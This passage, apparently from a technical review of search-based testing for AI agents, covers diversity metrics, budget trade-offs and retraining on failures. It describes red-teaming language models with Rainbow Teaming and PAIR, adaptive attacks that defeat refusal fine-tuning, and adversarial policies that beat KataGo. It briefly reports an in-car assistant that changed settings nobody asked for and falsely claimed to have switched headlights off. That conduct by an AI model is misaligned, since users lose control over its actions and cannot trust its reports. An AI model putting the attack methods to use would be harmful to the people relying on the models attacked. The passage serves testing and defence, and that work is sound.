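| 20 in each of five | 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 91 in one, 1 in each of the others | 10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Counting categories can't distinguish the first row from the third. When a search misses half the categories, the Gini-Simpson index hardly drops but entropy drops more clearly, so *ASPIRE* recommends reporting both.

To measure how much the wording of prompts varies, red-teamers commonly use 1 − Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU measures how many sequences of words a prompt shares with the others. The score rises when an attacker replaces words with synonyms, even if the request stays the same. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) therefore adds distances between embeddings, which depend more on meaning.

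An embedding distance is hard to interpret on its own because its size depends on the embedding model. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* divides the mean distance between an attacker's prompts by the same mean before training. In one run, the ratio was 0.98 after nine updates and 0.64 after 24, so most of the loss of variety came after the ninth update. The ratio still uses a mean over all pairs, so two tight groups of prompts could score well, as archive A does.

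### Comparing two searches fairly

A search will do well on any diversity measure that it optimised, as MAP-Elites does when testers count the cells filled in its grid. For example, Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus on descriptors over which DeepJanus was not designed to spread its solutions. The same problem affects *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which reports 134 per cent more "violation diversity" by a measure that the paper defines and its tool is designed to increase.

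An outside measure of diversity can give a very different result from the archive itself. Rainbow Teaming filled most of its archive with successful attacks, but *OpenRT* (2026), which compares many attack methods, gives it a diversity score below 0.001, compared with 0.82 for the most varied method. However, *OpenRT* attributes the low score to nearly identical prompts for different harmful requests. Rainbow Teaming may have reused one wording for every request, in which case the score doesn't show how varied a full archive would be.

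It is best to compare the tools on descriptors that none of them used, chosen before anyone has seen the results. For example, if the searches used the road's number of turns and tightest radius, the tester could compare the car's speed and position when it left the lane. STELLAR-D's evaluation only partly does this. It pools the failures of all tools and clusters them by the embeddings of request and answer. But STELLAR-D's search already rewarded distance between request embeddings and used the same embedding model to remove duplicates, so the clusters may favour STELLAR-D.

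All tools also need the same map. Zohdinasab and colleagues set each axis to run from the lowest to the highest value that any tool reached. If every tool had its own range, a tool that produced only bends of 20 to 30 metres could fill as many cells as one that covered 10 to 200 metres.

A search that finds more failures will usually fill more cells or clusters, even if its failures are no more varied. To remove this effect, STELLAR-D's evaluation takes the smallest number of failures that any tool found and draws that many at random from each tool's results, 20 times over. These are the averages from its safety tests of six language models:

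| Search | Failures per run | Clusters covered by equal samples |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 207 | 50% |
| STELLAR-D | 115 | 60% |
| Random | 77 | 65% |

Random sampling found the fewest failures but the most varied ones. Over all five systems tested, it tied with the best version of STELLAR-D at 78 per cent. This measures variety per failure, so the full set of 207 failures might well cover more clusters than the 77 from random sampling. A fair report therefore also needs the total number of failures, the coverage of the full set, and results from random search. In the driving tests of *Dynasto* (2026), a genetic search found slightly more clusters of failures than random search, but the difference wasn't significant.

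Since every search involves chance, the tester should repeat each one with different random seeds. Zohdinasab and colleagues ran each tool ten times on the driving task. They used a significance test to check whether a difference between tools could be due to chance, and the Vargha-Delaney effect size to measure how consistent the difference was. This effect size is the probability that a random run of tool A beats a random run of tool B, counting ties as half. If A finds more failing cells in 70 of the 100 possible pairs of runs, fewer in 20 and the same number in 10, the effect size is 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference.

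Samuelsen and Glette use a related number, Cliff's delta, which is the share of pairs that A wins minus the share that B wins, here 0.50. They extend it to two measures by counting a win only if one run Pareto-dominates the other. They applied it to coverage and precision, but a tester could use the number of failures and the number of clusters. A run that finds more failures but fewer kinds of failure would then not count as a win.

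### Different scenarios with one cause

An agent can fail for the same reason in two scenarios that differ on every descriptor. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a vehicle in the opposite lane that has no influence on the tested car. Removing it changes the scenario but not the failure. The paper therefore compares only the causal links from the scene and the car's actions to the violation.

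Most studies group failures by how the run unfolded. *DreamTest* uses a method from *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), which records one or two quantities at every step, such as the position of the parking car or the height of the humanoid's torso. It adds zeros to the shorter runs so that all have the same length, then sorts the runs into k groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The added zeros can cause two identical crashes at different times to end up in different groups. For the DonkeyCar, they can also be mistaken for real readings, because a zero means that the car is exactly on the centre line.

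The choice of k can change which tool covers the most groups. In one DonkeyCar comparison, several rival methods covered more groups than DreamTest when k was small, but DreamTest covered more when k was large. The researchers therefore report results for every k from 2 to 40.

Testers can group failing images by activations, the internal numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Q-DEG took these from the robot's own model. Aghababaeyan and colleagues instead used a separate image network, and added the correct label and the classifier's wrong one. Their algorithm discards failures that don't belong to any dense group, which makes the groups cleaner but may remove a rare failure the tester would want to see.

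Checking such clusters requires knowing the true causes. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) created failures with nine known causes, for example by adding a mask, sunglasses or blur to images that a network had handled correctly. The purity of a cluster is the share of its images that have the most common cause. A cluster of eight images with masks and two with sunglasses has a purity of 0.8. Among 99 combinations of methods, those that further trained the feature network on the task's own images gave less pure clusters. Because a cluster with a single image is always pure, the study also checked how many of the known causes the clusters covered.

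People can also name the causes themselves, as they did for TiZero's eleven weaknesses. For STELLAR-D, a BMW expert read 20 tests from each cluster of an in-car assistant's failures. The expert considered all the proposed types realistic but recommended merging related clusters, which left six types. In this one expert's view, there were therefore fewer kinds of failure than automatic clusters.

The review also shows why text alone isn't enough to tell failures apart. The paper's examples of two of the six types contain the same reply from the assistant. In one, the assistant had changed windows and headlights that nobody had mentioned. In the other, it claimed to have switched off headlights that were still on. For the review, the researchers included a record of what had changed in the car.

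### The repair test

The most direct way to test whether two failures are different is to fix one and see whether the other disappears. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) defines a bug this way for ordinary software, so two crashing inputs show the same bug if one minimal fix stops both crashes. The researchers ran 57,142 crashing inputs on 812 successive versions of one program and traced nearly all to nine fixes.

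They then checked two common shortcuts for removing duplicates. Comparing which parts of the code each input ran gave 57,044 "unique" crashes, or 6,339 times the true number of bugs. Comparing the last three function calls before the crash gave 595, or 66 times the true number. The second shortcut also merged different bugs in about 16 per cent of its groups. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes both overcounting and merging in tests of firmware, the software built into devices.

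These errors can change which tool seems better. In the 2018 study, one tool found significantly more "unique" crashes than the other, but the difference in the number of bugs found was not significant (p = 0.066). Cells and clusters are similar shortcuts, and *DreamTest* states that its clusters are only a proxy for causes.

A neural network has no faulty line of code to fix, so repairing it means retraining it. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried this on two image classifiers, using the ten largest clusters of images that the original networks had misclassified. For each cluster, they retrained the network on its original data plus 85 per cent of the cluster, then tested it on the other 15 per cent and on the other clusters. They repeated this five times per cluster.

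| Network | Correct on the rest of the same cluster | Correct on the other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

The gap supports the idea that clusters correspond to different causes. But the clusters were built partly from the correct and wrong labels, so retraining may just have taught the network to avoid one confusion. Part of the 28 to 30 per cent may also come from retraining itself, which can change the answers on borderline images regardless of the new data.

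Aghababaeyan and colleagues then estimated the number of faults by counting clusters, as *CAFD* (2026) still does, and tested whether more varied test sets find more faults. Their best diversity measure was the volume that the images span in feature space. Its rank correlation with the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39, so variety accounted for at most about 15 per cent of the differences in fault count between test sets. They had first tried each measure on sets of images with a known number of classes, and rejected one because its score didn't rise as they added classes. A tester can check a diversity measure in the same way, using failures she knows to be different.

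These numbers come from image classifiers, and the test takes much more computing time for agents. Ten clusters with five repeats take 50 retrainings, and training TiZero once took 45 days. A tester could continue training the finished policy instead of starting again, and test only the largest groups of failures. She also needs a control version that gets the same extra training without any of the failures. Suppose retraining on failures at sharp bends also fixes 65 per cent of the failures at double bends and 25 per cent of those on long straights, while the control fixes 20 per cent of each. The failures at sharp bends and double bends then probably share a cause, and she should count them as one group.

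## Divide the budget between breadth and depth

A run that fills a new cell can't also be used to search for a more severe version of a known failure. With 10,000 simulations, a grid of 2,500 cells averages 4 runs per cell, and a grid of 100 cells averages 100 runs per cell. A search with a single objective uses all 10,000 on one target.

A rough model shows the effect on severity. Suppose the worst crash is 30 improvements away from the first failure, and one in ten mutations of the current best road produces the next improvement. A search that always mutates its best road reaches the worst crash in about 300 runs. MAP-Elites picks every elite equally often, so with 100 filled cells it mutates that road once in 100 runs and makes about 10 of the 30 improvements in its budget of 10,000 runs. With 2,500 filled cells, it makes an average of 0.4 improvements.

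The model is biased against MAP-Elites because it assumes that other cells never contribute and that the path never ends. If the path instead ends after 12 improvements, at a road that no small change makes worse, the single-objective search reaches that road after about 120 runs and wastes the other 9,880.

Which risk matters more depends on who is testing. A designer who needs a repair list learns more from twenty mild failures with different causes than from making one crash slightly worse, so she should favour breadth, on a grid coarse enough that each cell gets a few dozen runs. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can spend the whole budget on the first promising weakness. A regulator concerned with the most severe outcome needs deep searches in several regions, because a search that gets stuck on a moderate failure may miss a worse one elsewhere and leave the regulator falsely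 reassured.

### How breadth can help depth

Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. One picture of a car descended from a picture of an alien face. A program searching for a car would have discarded the face because it looks nothing like one. Intermediate solutions like this are called stepping stones.

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, tested how well search algorithms could recreate pictures that people had bred. They expected quality-diversity search to do better because it protects dissimilar solutions in separate niches, and they report that it "far outperforms" a search for resemblance alone. That search used NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks and already protects those with unusual structures. *Accelerating Evolutionary Design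 Exploration with Predictive and Generative Models* (Gaier, 2020), a thesis, argues that variety in the solutions' form or behaviour matters more than variety in their encoding. For a tester, this favours descriptors of what happens in a run over differences between lists of road coordinates. But objective-based search was already known to fail at picture-matching, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence about an ordinary driving test.

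*MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) provides a more balanced comparison. It evolved the bodies and controllers of modular robots with MAP-Elites, an ordinary search, and a search that had diversity as a second objective. MAP-Elites found the best single robot as well as the most varied ones. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) points out that most studies compare quality-diversity search only with single-objective search, so they can't show whether the grid is needed or whether any method of keeping a varied population would do. Fontaine and colleagues cite work in which other population-based algorithms without an archive matched or beat MAP-Elites at finding the single best solution.

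Too much breadth can also make stepping stones harder to find. According to *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017), novelty search in a large descriptor space can spend most of its runs in regions that never lead to anything useful. *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites* (Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues, 2025) still describes their role as poorly understood.

### What the proofs cover

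*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) proves that breadth can make an enormous difference on two classes of problem. The paper compares MAP-Elites with the (μ+1)-EA, a simple evolutionary algorithm that keeps μ solutions and replaces the worst whenever a mutation produces a better one. Both algorithms use the same mutations, and μ equals the number of cells in MAP-Elites. They differ only in that a new solution in MAP-Elites competes with the occupant of its own cell.

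In the first class of problem, the search chooses at most k of n items to maximise a value f. Adding an item never lowers the value, and each item adds roughly less the more items are already there. A tester might face such a problem when adding up to five hazards, such as glare or a parked van, to a drive from a list of 20. The descriptor is the number of items chosen. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how closely the problem obeys diminishing returns, and MAP-Elites reaches at least

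(1 − e^(−γ)) × (best possible value)

in expected polynomial time, which means that the number of runs grows no faster than some fixed power of n. With γ = 1, the guarantee is 63 per cent of the best value. On at least one problem with γ = 1, the (μ+1)-EA needs expected exponential time to reach about half.

The reason is easiest to see when γ = 1. If the best five hazards would together close the gap to the best value, at least one of them closes at least a fifth of it. Adding that hazard to the best set of two gives a set of three, which goes in the next cell and competes only with other sets of three. After five such steps, at most 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of the gap remains.

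Polynomial time can still mean thousands of runs. With 20 hazards there are 21 cells, so each run of MAP-Elites has at least a 1 in 21 chance of picking the right elite, and about one mutation in 53 adds the right hazard and changes nothing else. Building up from no hazards to five therefore takes at most about 5,600 runs on average. A greedy program that tries every remaining hazard at each step and keeps the most damaging one needs 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 = 90 runs for the same guarantee.

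The guarantee also disappears when two hazards are harmless alone but cause a crash together, which may be the case where a tester most wants it. γ is then 0, and so is the guaranteed share of the best value. One example is a failure caused by two assistance functions that each work correctly alone.

The second class is set cover, in which the search must choose sets that together contain all m elements and have the lowest total weight. For example, the sets may be roads, and the elements may be ten known failures that the chosen roads must reproduce. In expected polynomial time, MAP-Elites finds a collection whose weight is at most ln m + 1 times the minimum, or about 3.3 times for ten failures. On some problems, the (μ+1)-EA needs exponential time to get below 2^(m+1)/m times the minimum, or about 205 times for ten failures.

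*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) had already proved the 63 per cent guarantee for strictly diminishing returns. In both papers, the descriptor counts the steps by which a good solution is built, so each cell leads to the next. The number of turns in a road may not be related to a crash in this way. Qian and colleagues also compare MAP-Elites with a deliberately simple algorithm. The exponential times apply only to particular problems in the class.

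### A failure that took a long, focused search

The best case for depth comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained a second neural network, the adversary, in games against frozen copies of KataGo. When planning ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary loses almost every game, they started with an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

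The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After 20 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without look-ahead search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes and repeated the attack.

Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the computing time used to train KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture. It lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games even with 4,096 search steps per move, enough for it to play far better than any human. The adversary loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot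 more than 90 per cent of the time.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer began a small share of the program's training games from such ring positions. The program soon defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others.

| Defence | New attack | Adversary's wins | KataGo-style program's search steps per move |
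|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | "gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | ring around a small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | elongated ring | 81% | 512 |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

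In the gift attack, the program needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The elongated-ring attack took less than 5 per cent of the computing time spent on the defended program, but it won only 4 per cent of games when that program used 4,096 search steps. The defences therefore made some attacks harder without removing the weakness.

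A broad archive of adversaries probably couldn't have found the ring attack on the same budget of 2,223 GPU-days. An equal split among 100 cells would give each about 22 GPU-days, roughly what the passing trick took. Cells could share some of their training, but most new adversaries would still lose every game against the finished KataGo, leaving no differences in score to guide the search.

An archive of board positions looks more promising. As in the football tests, the search could rearrange pieces and look for positions where the program's quick estimate differs from the result of playing on. Each estimate takes little time, so the tester could try far more candidates. But random changes would rarely complete a ring of dozens of stones, and only someone who already suspected rings would use them as a descriptor. Finding such a position also wouldn't prove that an opponent could steer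 KataGo into it. A tester could use the archive to find positions that KataGo misjudges and then train an adversary to reach them, which neither study tried.

Deep searches also missed attacks. The first search found only the passing trick, and Wang and colleagues found the ring attack after ruling that trick out. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack after starting from an early version of the adversary that hadn't yet learned to build rings. Even a team that wants only severe failures should therefore vary its starting points and rule out failures it already knows about.

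### Mixed procedures

The simplest way to combine the two is to search broadly first and then optimise from selected elites. With 10,000 runs, a tester could spend 6,000 on a grid of 100 cells, or 60 per cell, and the other 4,000 on local searches. She might start eight searches with 250 runs each, then give the two that improve most another 1,000 each. The eight starting elites should come from different parts of the grid, since the eight highest scorers may be close together and lead to the same optimum. A near miss that improved quickly is also worth including.

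Alternating between breadth and depth avoids having to decide when the broad phase is over. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes *Go-Explore*, an extension of MAP-Elites that keeps an archive of stepping stones, returns to one, explores from there and adds any new ones it finds. A tester who can save a simulation's state can use this to resume a drive from a promising moment.

Several emitters can divide the work within a single search. Fontaine and colleagues tried an optimising emitter, which runs CMA-ES but restarts from a random elite. On a benchmark with many false peaks and 20 parameters, it scored 96.9 out of 100, compared with 94.7 for CMA-ES alone and 88.4 for MAP-Elites. With 100 parameters, it scored 83.4, slightly below CMA-ES at 85.3. It filled fewer cells than CMA-ES in both cases, so it needs other emitters to supply variety. Changing CMA-MAE's threshold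 rate can also adjust the balance between breadth and depth.

An adaptive grid changes its cells during the search. MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries, for example, moves the boundaries between cells according to the descriptors it has found. A tester could also start with 100 cells and split only those that contain failures. If 12 cells contain failures after 5,000 runs, splitting each into four gives 48 smaller cells. The remaining 5,000 runs allow about 104 per smaller cell, if the search selects parents only from those cells and most of their offspring stay there.

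A surrogate model can ease the trade-off between breadth and depth, because simulation results from one cell also improve its predictions in others. On benchmark problems in aerodynamics, Gaier's method found hundreds of designs as good as the one an ordinary optimiser found with the same number of simulations. Driving scores are usually harder to predict than the drag of a wing, so the gain may be smaller in driving tests.

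### Reading the curves

To see whether the division is working, the tester should plot the number of failing cells and the highest failure score against the number of runs. Here are two invented searches, sorted into the same grid of 2,500 cells:

| Runs | Search A: failing cells | Search A: highest score | Search B: failing cells | Search B: highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 40 | 2.6 m | 6 | 2.9 m |
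| 5,000 | 75 | 2.6 m | 7 | 3.3 m |
| 7,500 | 108 | 2.7 m | 7 | 3.3 m |
| 10,000 | 139 | 2.7 m | 7 | 3.3 m |

Search A lacks depth. It keeps finding failures in new cells but rarely makes any of them more severe. Counting how often it replaced each elite would confirm this, since an elite that was never replaced is often just the first road that landed in its cell. Search B lacks breadth, and after 5,000 runs it improves on neither measure. The tester should have spent the second half of Search B's budget elsewhere.

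However, the highest score may have stopped rising because no worse failure exists, and the number of failing cells may have stopped rising because the agent passes everywhere else. Two small experiments can help the tester find out whether the budget is the problem. She can use 200 runs to optimise from the best elite, and if the score jumps from 2.7 to 3.2 metres, the search was giving too little of its budget to depth. She can use another 200 on random scenarios or unusually large mutations, and if several failures land in cells that had none, it was giving too little to breadth. If runs are noisy, she should re-test the new elites before drawing either conclusion.

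Early curves can also be misleading. In the Hearthstone experiment, CMA-ES settled quickly on one strategy, and MAP-Elites overtook it only later. MADRID also took time to outperform its randomly filled baseline. A tester who compares methods in a short trial should therefore check which curves are still rising at the end, and extend the trial if the second-place method is gaining.

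## Retrain the agent on the failures found

A developer can fine-tune the agent on the archive of failures, which means training an already trained model further on a small set of new examples. A failing scenario shows only what went wrong, so she also needs an example of the right behaviour for each one. She then tests the agent again, and how good the repair looks depends largely on which test she uses.

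### Teaching a language model to refuse

Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 Rainbow Teaming archives with a total of 1,500 prompts that attack the smaller Llama 2 model. They trained on 12 archives and held out the other three. A larger Llama 2 model wrote a safe refusal for each training prompt.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts that succeed, according to GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
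| Held-out prompts that succeed, according to Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of PAIR, a different attack program | 14% | 0% |
| Success of a second Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Helpfulness, scored by a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The held-out prompts were an easy test because they came from the same search against the same model as the training prompts. The second search adapted to the retrained model and still filled more than a third of its archive with successful attacks, so a developer who tested only on the held-out prompts would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

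Further rounds of search and fine-tuning may help, as Samvelyan and colleagues expect, but the Go program that went through nine such rounds still lost most of its games to one new attack when its own search was short. The 39 per cent also doesn't show whether the second search found new kinds of failure or old ones in new wording. To find out, a tester could cluster the prompts from both searches together and look for clusters that contain only prompts from the second.

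General performance hardly fell. The small drop in helpfulness suggests that the model didn't start refusing ordinary requests, but these tests don't cover harmless requests that sound dangerous. These are the requests that a model trained only on refusals is most likely to get wrong. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest adding ordinary helpful answers to the training data.

An archive made for one model may not help much in repairing another. Prompts worked about half as often on other models as on their original target, but the rate varied greatly. Of the prompts found against Mistral 7B, 65 per cent worked on Vicuna 7B and only 1 per cent on Llama 2.

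### Teaching a robot other wordings

Srikanth and colleagues could repair their robot policies without recording new demonstrations. They had 50 demonstrations per task, all labelled with the original instruction, and relabelled most of them with eight instructions from Q-DIG. They held out two more instructions per task. The table gives success rates in simulation, in per cent, before and after retraining on these demonstrations. The last three rows use instructions that were not in the training data.

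| Test instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 → 93.8 | 96.8 → 96.4 | 77.0 → 64.8 |
| Q-DIG | 63.9 → 88.9 | 67.5 → 73.4 | 33.7 → 55.1 |
| ERT | 66.2 → 66.9 | 62.3 → 70.8 | 18.1 → 37.6 |
| Rephrase | 90.3 → 84.7 | 90.7 → 95.7 | 28.2 → 47.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT gained 25 points on new instructions from Q-DIG and less than one on those from ERT, and it lost almost six on plain paraphrases. It seems to have learned the style of Q-DIG's instructions more than how to handle unfamiliar wording. The other two models improved on all three kinds of unseen instruction, but GR00T N1.6 lost 12 points on the original ones.

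Srikanth and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on instructions from the two rival generators, ERT and Rephrase. Averaged over all the test instructions, ERT gave the best result for OpenVLA-OFT (87 per cent, against 82 for Q-DIG), Q-DIG was best for GR00T N1.6 (49 against 37), and all three tied for π0.5. On a second set of simulated tasks, Rephrase helped OpenVLA-OFT most. Q-DIG's more varied archive therefore wasn't consistently the better training set. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at the original instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on them fell from 97 per cent to 62 after training on Rephrase's instructions. Srikanth and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to rely on irrelevant details of the wording.

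On the real arm, the wording that had failed in all ten attempts succeeded in seven after training on other Q-DIG instructions. A scenario that always fails may therefore still be fixable through retraining.

### Learning from the robot's own successes

In Q-DEG, the method that rearranges the scene, the robot learns from its own successful runs, without a person or stronger model supplying the right behaviour. For each scene where the robot had both succeeded and failed, Zhao and colleagues kept the shortest successful run as a training example. They added a tenth of the original training data so that the robot wouldn't forget its standard tasks, and held out a fifth of the scenes for testing. The table compares success rates on the standard tasks with the mean success rate over all three methods' held-out scenes, calculated from their results.

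| Fine-tuned on | π0-FAST: standard | held-out | OpenVLA-OFT: standard | held-out | π0.5: standard | held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.8% | 37.3% | 96.2% | 49.7% | 98.4% | 56.8% |
| Random changes | 68.6% | 43.0% | 94.8% | 61.9% | 85.6% | 63.1% |
| CMA-ES scenes | 82.6% | 33.2% | 86.7% | 57.5% | 93.6% | 74.3% |
| Q-DEG scenes | 89.6% | 44.9% | 93.8% | 74.4% | 95.6% | 76.0% |

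This is better evidence for breadth than the Q-DIG results, because the CMA-ES baseline searches the same scenes for failures with the same optimiser and lacks only the reward for variety. The scenes CMA-ES finds cluster around a few arrangements. Training OpenVLA-OFT on them raised its success on held-out scenes of the same kind only from 46 to 48 per cent, while training on Q-DEG's scenes raised it to 76. Q-DEG's advantage varied by model. π0.5 did better on the CMA-ES scenes after CMA-ES training (69 per cent) than after Q-DEG training (58), and for π0-FAST, Q-DEG was barely ahead of random changes on the held-out scenes.

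Fine-tuning can also replace one failure with another. In a task on a real robot arm, the original policy often reached for an empty spot to the upper right of the bowl. After fine-tuning on CMA-ES scenes, it often ended up to the lower right instead. Zhao and colleagues had given the original policy the same amount of extra training on its old demonstrations, so the comparison controls for the longer training.

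### Searching throughout training

All these repairs finish the search before training begins, whereas unsupervised environment design runs the two together. A program keeps choosing or building scenarios, usually called levels, to suit the agent's current ability. Training now changes the agent during the search, so the program and the agent keep changing each other's problem, which *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes as particularly non-stationary.

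POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) was an early method of this kind. It keeps pairs of an environment and an agent that is learning to solve it. It mutates the environments and admits a new one only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents. It also tries agents in each other's environments, since a skill learned in one may help solve another. This produces a collection of specialists, whereas a developer usually wants one agent that can handle every environment.

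PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a single agent for use, together with a second agent and a program that builds levels. The builder's reward is an estimate of regret (how much better the best possible policy would have done):

estimated regret = second agent's reward − first agent's reward

If the second agent gets round a bend and scores 9.5 while the first leaves the road and scores 0, the builder's reward is the difference, 9.5. Once the first agent learns to get round the bend, the difference disappears and the builder has to look for something harder. But the builder misses any weakness that both agents share, just as MADRID misses a mistake that TiZero shares with a reference policy.

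Prioritised level replay, as described in *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), generates levels at random instead of training a builder to make them. It runs the agent on these levels and stores those with the highest estimated regret. It then trains the agent on stored levels, preferring those with high regret scores and those it hasn't used for a while. A stricter version trains only on stored levels, never on new random ones. ACCEL also makes small edits to high-scoring levels and stores the edited versions if they score well too, so a maze can become difficult one wall at a time.

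ACCEL resembles MAP-Elites without the grid, so it doesn't reserve a place for different kinds of levels. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes two remedies. Diversity-UED adds a measure of distance between levels, because methods like ACCEL may keep selecting similar ones. CENIE favours levels that take the agent into states and actions it has seldom experienced. The opponent also matters in two-player games, so MAESTRO, a method in Samvelyan's thesis, keeps a separate store of high-regret levels for each opponent.

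*Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (Norstein, Ellefsen and Glette, 2023) uses a grid of 625 cells, each holding a terrain and a simulated creature that walks across it. The program mutates the creature every time and the terrain one time in five, then keeps the pair in which the creature gets furthest for each cell. A tester's archive would instead keep the worst failure in each cell. With maximum height and average steepness as descriptors, the search explored more terrains than with learned descriptors and solved more of the difficult ones, though the total number solved was about the same. The paper doesn't compare its method with POET.

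A tester could use such an archive to separate hard terrains from impossible ones. If a creature has crossed a terrain, the terrain is passable, though perhaps not with the body of the robot under test.

### Why the worst failures can be poor lessons

An agent that learns from reward improves by doing more of whatever earned more. If it fails every time in the same way, every attempt earns the same and it has nothing to build on. Rutherford and colleagues therefore score a level by its learnability. If the agent succeeds with probability p,

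learnability = p × (1 − p)

Learnability is the agent's success rate on a level multiplied by its failure rate. The success rate is the chance of a success to learn from, and the failure rate is the room left for improvement. Learnability is 0 for a level the agent always fails or always solves, and 0.25 for one it solves half the time. Q-DIG's failure score uses the same formula.

A tester's archive selects against learnability. Suppose one road makes the car fail in every run, and another in the same cell makes it fail in 60 per cent of runs. The archive keeps the first, with a learnability of 0, and discards the second, with 0.24. When Zhao and colleagues drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, 3,200 runs gave them an average of 179 scenes with mixed results for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. The extreme case was π0-FAST, which had no successes to imitate.

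This applies only when the agent has to discover the right behaviour itself. Llama 2 could learn from prompts it always failed on because another model wrote the refusals, and OpenVLA-OFT had human demonstrations. A developer with a source of correct answers can use the worst failures directly. Otherwise, she needs similar but easier cases, such as the frontier pairs that DeepJanus collects. A tester should pass these on with the archive.

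### Regret estimates that reward mastered levels

In theory, regret avoids both impossible and mastered levels. In practice the best possible reward is unknown, and a common substitute, called MaxMC, is

MaxMC = average over the run of (highest reward so far on this level − reward the agent predicts)

The estimate depends on how accurate the agent's predictions are. If a car earns 10 on a road every time but predicts 7, its apparent regret is 3, although it has nothing left to learn. Positive value loss, another substitute for regret, averages how far a run exceeded the agent's predictions and has the same weakness.

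Rutherford and colleagues checked both estimates of regret, MaxMC and positive value loss, on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, chosen to cover success rates evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that levels the agent had mastered often scored as high as useful ones. They conclude that these methods spend much of the training on levels the agent can already solve, probably because a robot that sees little of its surroundings predicts its reward badly. Training on true regret worked well in settings where they could calculate it, so the problem was the estimates.

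An alternative, Sampling For Learnability, regularly runs the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of each training batch from them. It did better than random levels, prioritised replay and ACCEL on four tasks. It needs outcomes that are clearly a success or a failure, and a very fast simulator. At a minute per drive, running each of the 5,000 levels once would take about three and a half days, and the method repeats this throughout training.

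Their evaluation method would also suit a tester who wants to check a repair. They sample 10,000 random solvable levels, find the small percentage on which the trained agent does worst, and run it again on those levels before reporting its success rate. The fresh runs remove levels that looked bad only by chance.

### When high regret teaches nothing

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows with two kinds of maze that training can stall even when regret is computed exactly. In a T-shaped maze, the goal is at the left or right end, and the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 otherwise. The agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average, while a policy that happened to turn the correct way would earn 1. The agent's regret is therefore 1, and training can't reduce it. In the ordinary mazes,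 reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret is at most 0.9.

A program that always picks the level with the highest regret will choose T-mazes forever, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. The agent will still meet the usual training goal, minimax regret, which requires only that the worst regret on any level be as low as possible.

Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in rounds. Once the agent has done what it can on the highest-regret levels, their algorithm, ReMiDi, freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise there, sets those levels aside, and trains the agent on the rest. They prove that a round never raises the worst regret on the remaining levels or changes the worst regret on the earlier levels. They report that the agent keeps learning with ReMiDi where ordinary regret-based training stalls. However, they call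 the algorithm a proof of concept, and running it until it has covered every level is infeasible in practice.

Learnability doesn't solve this problem either. An agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the maze gets the maximum learnability score of 0.25. A road on which the car fails in half its runs because of random simulator errors gets the same score. A developer who selects training scenarios by learnability should check whether the success rate p rises after some training on them, and drop those where it doesn't.

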